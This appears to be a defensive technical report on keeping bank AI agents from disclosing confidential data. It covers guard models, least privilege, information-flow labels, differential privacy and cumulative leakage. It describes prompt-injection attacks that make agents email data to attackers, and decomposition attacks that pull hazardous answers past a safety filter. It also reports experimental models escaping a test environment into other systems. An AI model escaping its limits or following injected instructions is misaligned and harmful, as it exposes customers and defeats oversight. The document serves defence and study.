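*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber runs on customer-facing agents. Each agent has its own lists of what users may ask, what it may answer and what to block, instead of sharing one list of harms with all other agents. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B checks each request before the agent receives it and each final reply before the user sees it.

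Much of the design is meant to make the guard fast. The guard answers with a single token, allow or block. About 93% of each prompt is fixed instructions and policy, so the server can reuse its earlier processing of that part. On a single processor handling 5 to 50 requests a second, the median delay was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. Commercial models reached over a network could not consistently meet the 100-millisecond target.

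Pal and colleagues also built a test set of 2,180 messages for four kinds of agent, including one for banking. Given only a general description of the agent, the guard wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A list of allowed purposes cut this to 9.9%, and revising the wording after reviewing the errors cut it to 4.7%. The guard wrongly blocked just under 4% of legitimate messages in all three versions. With only a list of forbidden purposes, it wrongly approved 49.0% of the messages it should have blocked, mostly harmless requests outside the agent's job.

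This supports using approved lists, with some reservations. Pal and colleagues labelled the test messages using the same lists of allowed purposes that the guard applied. The figures also combine requests and replies, so they don't show how many bad outputs the guard would catch. Finally, a list of purposes mainly tests whether a reply is on topic. If the bank's agent is allowed to explain funds, a promise of returns can fit that purpose, so the bank still needs a specific rule against it.

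Adding the forbidden list to the allowed one reduced wrong approvals to 2.0% but raised wrong blocks to 8.2%. Pal and colleagues preferred the allowed list alone because its overall accuracy was slightly higher. A bank might reasonably choose the combination for topics where a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong block.

Pal and colleagues report that, in production, the guard blocks under 1% of legitimate interactions and allows under 2% of those it should stop. They first run each new policy in shadow mode, applying it to a sample of live traffic without blocking anything. People then review cases where the new and old policies disagree to determine which is wrong. If the new policy passes, it takes effect for a limited share of traffic, and the operators can restore the old version if problems appear.

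A bank copying the design would have to decide how to handle long conversations. The guard's server rejects prompts above a length limit, about 2.1% of Uber's traffic, without checking them. If the bank let these prompts through anyway, anyone could avoid the guard by making the conversation long enough.

The guard also checks each turn separately and does not inspect tool calls, so it would miss the bank agent's emails. *Jev-Guard* includes a separate gate for an agent's actions. This gate added 1.33 seconds per task on average, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language model trained as a judge.

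## Restricting what the agent can read and where data can flow

Most of the checks so far examine text the model has already written, so they must detect a violation in whatever form it takes. Masking card numbers before the model reads them avoids this problem. A bank can extend that idea by controlling everything the agent reads and where each piece of data may go.

### Querying as the customer

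The easiest way to connect an agent to a database is to give it one account that can read every customer's record and rely on the model to retrieve only the right one. At a bank with 2 million customers, a single prompt injection could then expose any customer's record.

The principle of least privilege is to give each user or program only the access its task requires. The bank can apply it by running every query with the permissions of the customer who is logged in:

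1. When the customer logs in, the login system issues a short-lived token that identifies the customer to the bank's other systems.
2. The model generates a call to look up an account. The program attaches the token, which the model never sees and can't change.
3. The database adds a condition to the query, so that it returns only rows belonging to that customer.
4. If an injected instruction makes the model ask for a neighbour's account, the query returns nothing.

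The agent might still send the customer's data to the wrong place, but it cannot disclose any other customer's. This restriction helps less when agents work for employees, because an employee may have permission to open thousands of records.

Copying data can undo this protection. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that files usually carry no access rules for their contents, so an agent that can open a file can read all of it. If someone exports the accounts table to a spreadsheet in a folder the agent can read, the condition on the database does not apply to that copy.

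### Fewer fields and fewer rows

In the failed-payment example, the customer's own permissions would stop the agent from reading the staff notes, provided the database doesn't let customers read them. The agent could still read the home address and the balance, which it doesn't need to answer the question.

The bank can build the lists it has already made of the fields each kind of task needs into the database as views, which are stored queries that expose only chosen columns. The view for failed payments might contain the amount, the shop, the date and the reason code, and the tool might return only Tuesday's payment instead of a year of transactions. In the AgentLeak benchmark, agents typically needed about three of 29 private fields, so a perfect filter would have removed about 90% of those fields before the model started.

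The idea is older than agents. Lahjouji and Colaco trace it to "Hippocratic databases", which store a purpose and the person's consent with the data and check both whenever someone requests access.

The main drawback is that the agent becomes less flexible. If the customer then asks where the bank is sending a new card, the agent needs another tool and another query. Someone also has to maintain a view for each task. Free text is hard to filter by column, too. A notes field may contain a harmless remark about opening hours next to a suspicion of fraud, so the bank should usually withhold the whole field.

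### What US banks restricted in late 2026

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks have taken similar steps with their own agents. The banks acted after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and got into systems at Hugging Face, an AI company, and at other organisations.

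According to unnamed sources, the banks are separating agents from critical systems, restricting the agents' credentials, and managing their access through the programs that already govern other users' access. The banks are also isolating test environments from the systems that run daily operations. One source added that banks now limit how long an agent can run, store passwords and records where it can't reach them, and plan how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down.

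The banks mainly worry about agents breaking into other systems, but the same restrictions also help keep an agent from telling a customer too much, because it can't disclose records it has no access to. Reuters does not report how far any bank has got in applying the limits, or whether they have prevented any incidents.

### Placeholders that trusted software fills in

Some tasks require the agent to send a value that the model doesn't need as input. If a customer asks for a balance by email, the program can give the model the placeholder `[BALANCE_1]` instead of the amount. The model writes "Your balance is [BALANCE_1]", and the program inserts $1,204 just before sending the email. The amount never appears in the model's input, in the log of that input or on the servers of the company that runs the model.

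An injected instruction can still misuse a placeholder. It could make the model put `[BALANCE_1]` in an email to a stranger or in a web address, and software that doesn't check the destination would fill in the real value. The program must therefore store the permitted recipients with each value and never insert values into links.

Placeholders also fail when the model needs the actual value to choose its next step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of prompt injection attacks on agents. In 18.7% of the banking tasks, the main model only had to pass values along without seeing them. Another 37.5% needed a second, isolated model to process text, for example to summarise it. In the remaining 43.8%, the main model had to learn something from the data before it could choose its next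 action.

The model may need to learn very little about a customer's data to do its task. To decide whether to warn a customer about a $900 rent payment, it only needs to know whether the balance covers the payment, and ordinary code can answer yes or no. Costa and colleagues rank answers by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no up to free text. A bank can more readily allow answers that carry little information, although enough of them together would reveal the balance.

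### The same fact for different recipients

Suppose a customer named Maria has missed a card payment. The bank may tell her and include it in its monthly report to a credit bureau, but it may not tell her employer or her brother, who shares a different account with her. Because the rule depends on who receives the fact, no list of secret facts can express it.

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information instead of secrecy. It describes a flow by whom the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of data it is, and the conditions under which it moves, such as consent. For example, a reporting agreement lets the credit bureau receive the record of Maria's missed payment but not the staff notes.

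In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply such norms by themselves. They built 125 simulated office tasks, none involving an attack on the agent, with 25 in each of five directions: to a superior, to a subordinate, to a peer, across departments or organisations, and to an outside party. In each task, the agent searched emails, chats and calendars before writing its message. These usually contained four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not get.

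A violation is a message that disclosed at least one sensitive item. The leak rate is the share of sensitive items disclosed, and the last column gives the share of needed items that the agent conveyed.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Leak rate | Needed items conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.9% | 12.1% | 94.6% |
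| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive data | 21.3% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5, told to reason about roles first | 22.1% | 9.0% | 84.9% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 looks safest largely because it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Models that conveyed more of the needed information also tended to leak more, but the correlation across the nine models was only about 0.4. GPT-4.1 conveyed nearly as much as Grok-3 with about half as many violations, so a bank can reduce violations with little loss of needed information by choosing its model carefully.

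Prompts helped only modestly, as the two GPT-5 rows show. When users listed the sources the agent should consult, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled, and it conveyed less of what the recipient needed. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 also leaked more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models often miss sensitive details in long documents, and that large ones follow the user's instructions over unstated norms.

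These are 2024 and 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the items and judged the messages. People agreed with how it divided items into needed and sensitive 82.5% to 95% of the time, so some of the counted leaks are debatable. A bank doesn't have to leave many of these norms to the model, since software can look up recipient rules in tables, as with Regulation S-P. But software can't look up which data a newly written email contains.

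### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity and source, carries the labels through every step, and blocks flows that would violate them. A label can be just a list of who may read the data.

Suppose Ana and Ben share an account, and Ana also has her own savings account. Ana asks the bank's agent to email Ben how much is left in the joint account for their holiday. The agent looks up the joint account and also the savings account, which it doesn't need for the task.

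1. **Label the sources.** The joint account record carries the label {Ana, Ben}, and the savings record carries {Ana}.
2. **Combine the labels.** Once the model has read both records, only people who may read both may read what it writes. In set notation, {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana} = {Ana}.
3. **Pass the label on.** The model drafts an email: "There's $2,300 in the joint account, and Ana has plenty put aside." The software labels the draft {Ana}.
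4. **Check at the exit.** Before sending, the program tests whether every recipient is on the label. Ben isn't, so it blocks the email. The same email to Ana would pass.

The result in step 2 always inherits the strictest restrictions of its inputs. "Plenty put aside" contains no digits or copied text, so a pattern search would miss it, and a classifier might too. The label catches it because it depends on what the model read, not how the output is worded. Information-flow control is therefore much better suited to paraphrased leaks than any check that examines the text.

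The same property causes false alarms. If the draft said only "There's $2,300 in the joint account", the program would still block it. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody can yet track reliably which inputs shaped a model's output, so the software has to assume that all of them did. The program would have let the email through if the agent had read only the joint account, which is another reason to restrict what the agent reads.

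A second kind of label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. Strangers can write payment references, so a reference is labelled "untrusted", and so is anything the model writes after reading it. Costa and colleagues describe one rule for each kind of label. The agent may take an action with consequences, such as changing an address, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. The second rule limits the damage from a prompt injection but doesn't prevent one. An injected instruction can't make the agent send Ana's balance to anyone the label doesn't list.

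Labels have no bearing on promises of investment returns, since a model can invent one without reading any confidential data.

### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

Two systems from 2025 applied these ideas to language-model agents. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built the first, CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out every step. The other processes untrusted text, such as payment references, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the bank's policies.

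In the failed-payment example, the program would look up the payment, have the second model explain the failure, and email the explanation to the address on file. An injected instruction could corrupt the explanation, but it couldn't add a second email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) puts this more precisely, saying that untrusted data may influence which of the planned branches the program takes but can't create new ones. This guarantee covers the sequence of actions, but whether confidential data can go to the wrong reader depends on the policies, which somebody has to write for each tool.

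FIDES, from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES replaces the data with a placeholder. The model can pass the placeholder on, have an isolated model answer a question about the hidden data, or open it to read the data. Opening it gives the whole conversation the stricter label, which may rule out later actions.

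Costa and colleagues proved that this design can prevent secret data from flowing directly to places an attacker can see. The proof does not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions, such as whether it called a particular tool. It also assumes that the labels are correct.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies enabled. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed without an attack.

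| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In banking, FIDES reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Many of these failures were deliberate, because the task required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is also how a prompt injection works. An agent that only answers questions about accounts would have this problem less often. The figures are also weak evidence of how much keeping customers' data apart would reduce task completion, since FIDES hid values in these tests only when they came from untrusted sources. Some tasks failed because the model handled placeholders poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, completion of the travel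 tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls its performance comparable to that of an unprotected agent, whereas *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss for this family of defences at up to 30% on AgentDojo. Such averages are of limited use to a bank because the loss depends heavily on how often a task needs untrusted data.

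### The 2026 successors

Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison between agents with and without such defences is unfair, because agents without them often have to ask a person before every consequential action, and benchmarks don't count those interruptions. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the model the labels and policies that apply, so that it can plan around them. Using o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without any human approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3%.

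In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the model write its actions in a programming language whose type checker rejects any program that would break the policy. The model can then correct the program before anything runs. Their system, ELBA, completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. It can also act on what it learns during a task, whereas CaMeL has to set its plan at the start.

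Data flow is harder to restrict when an agent has memory. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with its label, so that data restricted in Monday's session is still restricted on Tuesday. The planning model sees only a description of the stored result. The attack success rate fell to zero on AgentDojo and to 0.2% on a version with several linked requests. But SPA completed far fewer tasks with the label checks on, mainly because the checks rejected plans that used outside data in consequential actions. On AgentDojo it completed 53.0% of tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. On the linked-request version, the shares were 62.5% and 35.3%.

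Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked the first to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The second agent fetched the data, which contained an injected instruction. The first agent then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to the attacker. The bank would face the same risk when its agent describes a case to the disputes agent.

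Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. On the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop in completed tasks was modest for the strongest models and larger for weaker ones.

FlowSeal, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to the bank's disclosure problem because it protects personal records from people who ask for them persuasively. It takes ownership labels from the source systems, such as an email's sender or a document's access list. A program intercepts every outgoing call. It always allows recipients the data's owner trusts and always blocks those on a blacklist. For anyone else, if the agent has read protected records, a separate model compares those records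 with the draft and classifies the draft as "safe" or "blocked".

FlowSeal let through between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items, depending on the test, and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, against 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. That drop in completed tasks is small, but the separate model is a classifier, so the guarantee fails whenever it wrongly outputs "safe". Shim and colleagues also left prompt injection out of their threat model. A bank could adopt the labels and the interception, and replace the classifier with fixed rules for its most sensitive data.

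### Labels that are wrong, missing or ignored

A label protects data only if someone has applied it correctly and every program that handles the data enforces it. Labelling databases is fairly easy, because one label can cover a whole column. Documents are harder, since an employee may save a takeover plan in an ordinary folder. A bank can treat unlabelled documents as secret, but then the agent can't use most of them.

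Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how the second part can fail. Firms can label emails as confidential and set a data loss prevention policy to keep Copilot from processing them. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, reports that Copilot Chat summarised such emails even though the labels and policies were in place, a fault first identified on 21 January 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that the fault affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not inboxes.

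In a reply printed in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The emails were the user's own, but Microsoft conceded that Copilot should have excluded them and said it had deployed a configuration update to fix the fault.

The reply is partly reasonable, because the fault didn't show one employee another's email. But the firms had limited what the assistant could process as well as what people could read. Once a confidential email is in a model's input, its contents can end up in a document the user shares with someone else. In The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, the governance architect Harry Mylonas criticises executives who believe that applying a label fulfils their duty of care, when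 their protection is only as good as the provider's latest code.

A gap in coverage can have the same effect as a fault. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) explains that Copilot used to look up a file's label through the file's address in SharePoint or OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. Files on an employee's computer had no such address, so the policy didn't apply to them. Microsoft planned to close this gap between April and May 2026. A bank can find such gaps by placing a labelled test document in every location the agent can read and asking the agent to summarise each one.

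### Labels that spread until nothing may be sent

The opposite problem is label creep, in which restrictions accumulate as the agent works. If the bank's agent reads a staff note labelled "employees only" at the start of a chat, everything it writes afterwards inherits that label, so it can't even tell the customer when the branch opens.

Designers can reduce label creep by changing how agents share tools, work and data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents working through thousands of tasks and counted the tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the count in every arrangement they tried. So did dividing the work among more agents, since each then reads less. Letting agents exchange data directly also helped,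 because no agent in the middle picked up the label.

Each direct link adds monitoring work. Five agents that can all talk to each other have 10 links, and 20 agents have 190. The labels spread even in the best arrangement, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone isn't enough. Their simulation contained no language models, and the exact figures may not carry over to a real bank.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels this way in tests with a small open-weight model, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. This tradeoff may be acceptable for branch opening hours mixed with account data, but it is a poor one for inside information, where labels are used to avoid depending on an estimate.

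### Releasing data on purpose

The usual remedy for label creep is controlled release, also called declassification, in which a rule allows specified data to leave despite its label. Some releases can be automatic. For example, a full card number may carry a label that forbids sending it to anyone, while a small trusted program extracts the last four digits and labels them for the cardholder.

Other releases need a person's decision. Ana may want Ben to know about her savings, and the bank has no reason to stop her. *Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to one sender, one recipient, the exact content and the versions of the sources behind it, and allows it only once. At the bank, the program would show Ana the finished email and a button marked "Send to Ben". If the model then changed a word, Ana would have to approve the email again. The design does not control what Ben does with the email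 afterwards.

Frequent approval requests make approval less reliable, because people start to click without reading. Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of requests by letting a user approve a source once instead of approving each action that follows from it. In their example, a user who receives an email containing ten tasks makes one decision instead of ten. They offer this only for untrusted data and keep separate approvals for confidential data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. In their tests, they assumed that people would approve harmless requests, so they didn't measure how often a tired user would approve a harmful one.

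The person who approves a release must also have the right to release the data. Ana can release her own balance, but not a staff note about her, and a trader can't approve the release of a takeover plan to the trading desk. The customer-service agent should have no release rule or approval option for disclosing the existence of a suspicious activity report.

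## Limiting what many answers reveal together

Labels and approvals control whether one piece of data may go to one recipient. Even if every decision is correct, the recipient may be able to combine several answers to infer a fact the bank meant to keep secret.

Suppose the invented bank gives its managers an agent that answers questions about pay. The agent may not state anyone's salary, only averages for groups of at least five people. A manager asks for the average salary in a team of ten and gets $52,000. The manager then asks for the average among the members who joined before this year, which excludes one person, and gets $50,000. The ten salaries total 10 × $52,000 = $520,000 and the nine total 9 × $50,000 = $450,000, so the newcomer earns $70,000.

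This is called differencing. The group-size rule allows both queries because the groups have ten and nine members. Raising the minimum would not help, since exact averages for 1,000 employees and for 999 of them reveal the missing salary just as well. Neither reply contains an individual's salary, so the bank needs a cumulative rule to catch what a check of one reply at a time would miss.

### Refusing, capping and rounding

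The bank's software could refuse any query whose group differs from an earlier one by fewer than five people. That would block the manager's second question, but not a slightly longer series of questions. In a department of 20, the manager could ask for the total salary of everyone, then of the ten analysts, then of the nine clerks. Any two of these groups differ by at least ten people, yet subtracting the two smaller totals from the largest gives the salary of the head of department.

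For totals and averages, software can detect such combinations by using linear algebra to test whether some weighted sum of the answered queries isolates one person. This test can't account for what managers already know. If nine members of a ten-person team tell each other their salaries, the team's average reveals the tenth. Refusals also become more common as the history of answered queries grows, and they can reveal information themselves. If the system refuses to give an average that excludes this year's joiners, that suggests there are fewer than five of them.

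The simplest query budget caps the number of questions. It does little against differencing, which took two questions, but it works well when each answer reveals very little. Suppose the bank lets landlords ask, with an applicant's consent, whether the applicant's balance exceeds a given amount. Each answer can halve the range of possible balances, so 20 questions are enough to identify a balance below $10,000 to the cent, which is one of a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Three questions narrow the balance only to a range of about $1,250.

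Rounding makes the answers only slightly less useful to honest users. If the agent rounds both team averages to the nearest $1,000, the newcomer's salary could be anything from $60,500 to $79,500. But questions about other groups that include the newcomer may narrow that range, and rounding alone does not limit how much.

### What Dinur and Nissim proved

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who gets enough answers about a database can reconstruct most of it if the answers are sufficiently accurate. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, a 2020 post by Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, quotes a textbook's summary: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

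In the post's model, the attacker knows details that tell people apart, such as their ages and postcodes, and wants to learn one secret yes-or-no fact about each person, such as whether they have missed a loan payment. The attacker can ask only for counts, and every count is slightly wrong.

Suppose an attacker can ask how many customers in any group drawn from 100 have missed a payment, and every answer is off by less than 5. The attacker asks about every possible group, then picks any list of 100 yeses and noes that fits all the answers to within 5. If a list wrongly cleared 11 customers who had missed a payment, it would predict a count of 0 for the group made up of those 11, but the answer for that group would be above 6, so the attacker would reject the list. Any list that survives therefore wrongly clears at most 10 customers and wrongly flags at most 10, so it is right about at least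 80.

Nobody can ask all 2¹⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found a fast method whose number of random questions grows only in proportion to the number of people. It works if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people. For 10,000 customers, it works if the errors are well below 100, and a script could realistically ask an agent enough questions.

Larger errors stop the fast method from working but don't guarantee privacy. For example, if the bank based its answers on a random half of its customers, nobody could reconstruct the other half, but the answers might expose everything about the half it used.

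These attacks also work in practice. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports an attack that reconstructed data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to protect the data behind its statistics. In the paper's simulations, the attack's accuracy depended on the size of the database, the amount of noise and the number of queries. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

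### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any answer can depend on one person. Software adds random noise, enough that the same answer would have been almost as likely without that person's data. Matsumoto, Takakura and colleagues (2026), in *DPSQL+*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's records, and any set *S* of possible answers,

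Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

ε sets how strong the protection is, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. δ is a small allowance for exceptions, which the simplest version sets to zero. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, one person's records can make any answer at most 1.11 times as likely.

NIST's *Counting Queries* shows how to calculate the noise to add to a count. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so the software draws noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. The noise is between about -3/ε and 3/ε 95% of the time. Suppose the bank states how many customers are behind on a loan, and an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria is one of them.

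| ε | Size of the noise in 95% of answers | Highest the outsider's belief can go after one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Up to 30 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | Up to 6 | 62.2% |
| 1 | Up to 3 | 73.1% |
| 5 | Up to 0.6 | 99.3% |

At ε = 0.1, a count of 4,000 will usually be off by less than 1%, but a count of 12 will be too noisy to use. At ε = 5, the count is almost exact, but the guarantee gives almost no privacy. A vendor's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little unless the vendor also states ε.

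Salaries need more noise because one person can change the total by much more. If the bank caps each salary it counts at $200,000, then at ε = 1 the noise added to the total has an average size of $200,000. For the team of ten, that noise shifts the average salary by about $20,000, which hides the newcomer's salary but makes the answer useless. For 10,000 employees, it shifts the average by about $20. The guarantee holds no matter what anyone already knows, even against the nine colleagues who compared salaries.

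Each additional answer weakens the protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so *Private Queries with Sigma-Counting* (2025) defines a privacy budget as the largest total allowed. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.1 per query, the database answers ten queries and then stops. Tighter accounting methods, such as those in DPSQL+, allow more queries. If a bank renews a budget of 1 every month and uses all of it, the simple total for employees who stayed all year is still 12.

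Three details of implementation can undo this protection or break another rule:

- **Repeated questions:** If the software draws new noise each time, anyone can ask again and average the answers. Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, simulated this with medical values. The attacker's error fell from 21.8% after one query to 6.2% after 16. Their remedy is to add noise to each private value once, store the result, and calculate every later answer from it.
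- **Restarts:** DPSQL+ forgets how much of the budget it has spent when it restarts, so the bank's own software has to save the total.
- **Small groups:** Differential privacy does not enforce a minimum group size, which many data policies require separately. Noise can make a group of three look like a group of eight. Matsumoto and colleagues therefore test both the true count and the noisy one before releasing a group.

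Differential privacy protects only individuals' data within statistics, so it does not help when Maria asks for her own balance, which has to be exact. It also does not protect a company's secret, such as a planned takeover, because that is not one person's contribution to a total.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the current US guidance for judging differential privacy products. NIST explained that a lack of standards makes the technology harder to use well, and gave the example of a vendor promising that nobody could ever be re-identified.

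### From counts to sentences

An agent replies mostly in sentences, and there is no obvious way to add calibrated noise to a sentence. Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026) explain in *PIMENTO* that differential privacy needs a clear idea of one person's contribution, whereas facts about a person can be scattered through many documents or merely implied. PIMENTO converts the documents into a database, translates each question into a database query, and returns a noisy count. The bank could use this design to estimate how many complaint letters mention a wrong fee, but it would not help an agent reply to one of those letters.

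For free text, it is at least possible to measure what a series of answers has revealed. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare how strongly an attacker believes the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after a conversation:

leakage = *p*(after) × ln(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

If an attacker's belief in an answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still thinks the answer is very unlikely.

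Glukhov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a Llama Guard filter had flagged as unsafe. A small model asked a larger one related but permitted questions, and the filter checked both questions and answers. On biology, with Mistral as the small model, leakage averaged 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a method that tried to trick the larger model into answering outright. Asking related questions also triggered the filter less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15. The advantage was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

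A bank can use the same measure in testing. It can ask a separate model how likely it is that a suspicious activity report exists, with and without the whole conversation, and compare the two estimates. A reply that seems harmless by itself may, combined with earlier replies, reveal whether a report exists.

Turning the measure into a guarantee is much harder. Glukhov and colleagues proved that if each answer leaks at most a fixed amount on average, *k* answers together leak at most *k* times that amount, plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. They enforce the limit by returning blank replies at random. If an answer could leak 0.5 and the limit is 0.05, the system answers only one question in ten, even for honest users. The bank would also need to know the most that any answer could leak, and it has no practical way to calculate this for ordinary conversation.

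### How agents leak over many steps

An agent can reveal a fact piece by piece while doing its job. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gave research agents a company's private documents, a collection of web pages, and 1,001 tasks, most of which required both sources. A separate model tried to work out what the documents contained from the agent's web searches alone.

In one example, the agent ran two searches about a grocery chain's growth in online traffic in 2020. It then found the figure, 15%, in a private document and used it in a search on another subject. No single search revealed the secret, but together they suggested that the chain's online traffic had grown by 15%.

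With a small Qwen model, 34.0% of runs leaked something private. Telling models to protect privacy had inconsistent effects, and training only for better answers made the leaks worse. Training that also penalised searches that revealed private information reduced the leak rate to 6.5% and raised accuracy from 48.7% to 58.1%. That reduction is useful to a bank, but training is still a soft constraint.

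Several agents can also each hold one piece of a sensitive fact. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this with 119 scenarios in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. For instance, one agent could match customer numbers to names, and another could match the same numbers to medical purchases. The attacker was given a correct plan for combining the answers, so the results approximate a worst case. With two of the three models tested, agents that only reasoned step by step blocked 31% to 39% of the sensitive requests.

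When the agents instead considered what the questioner might be trying to infer, they blocked 89% to 97%, but only 53% to 62% of harmless tasks succeeded. A third method, which let the agents share their histories and gave each a veto, blocked 86% to 90%, while 66% to 70% of harmless tasks succeeded. Sharing histories seems worthwhile, though the models can make mistakes when they veto.

However, early disclosures may be a greater danger than slow accumulation. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), the average disclosure score rose from 0.020 after one turn to 0.321 after 20. But of 311 first disclosures of a protected value, 188 came between the first and third turns, and only 69 came after the tenth. Ending every conversation at ten turns would therefore have prevented at most 22% of these first disclosures. A bank should get its checks on single outputs working before it builds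 an elaborate system for tracking what many outputs reveal together.

### What the bank can keep count of

The ledger used to enforce a cumulative limit can record, for each release, the recipient, the people the data concerns, the fields or query involved, and any privacy budget spent. The scope of each running total determines which cumulative disclosures the ledger can help detect.

| Total kept for each | What it can catch | What it misses |
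|---|---|---|
| Session | A landlord who asks 20 questions in one chat | The same landlord starting a new chat |
| User | Questions spread over several days | Two users who share their answers |
| Data subject | Many people each learning a little about Maria | Secrets that are not about a person |

Totals for each data subject protect people best but are the most awkward to use. One employee's questions about Maria can use up the allowance that a colleague needs to handle her complaint. A statistic about 10,000 customers needs an entry for each of them, unless the bank counts it against a single budget for the whole database. The ledger also becomes sensitive, because it records who asked about whom.

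It is easy to decide how much of a privacy budget a noisy count uses, but hard to decide this for a sentence. *MNC* (2026) sets a limit for each disclosure and a cumulative budget, and deducts only for what it releases. It works on predefined kinds of disclosure, such as a redacted summary or a receipt, instead of unrestricted text. Lahjouji and Colaco still list accounting for a privacy budget over a whole agent session as an open problem. In the meantime, the bank can count concrete things, such as the yes-or-no answers a landlord has received about one applicant.

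### Why separate accounts defeat the count

Suppose the landlord asks ten questions and a friend with another account asks the other ten. If the bank keeps totals by user, it counts only half the information against each of them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that better analysis of the requests can't solve this in general. The service receives the same requests whether or not two users pool their answers, so any rule based on those requests must treat both cases alike.

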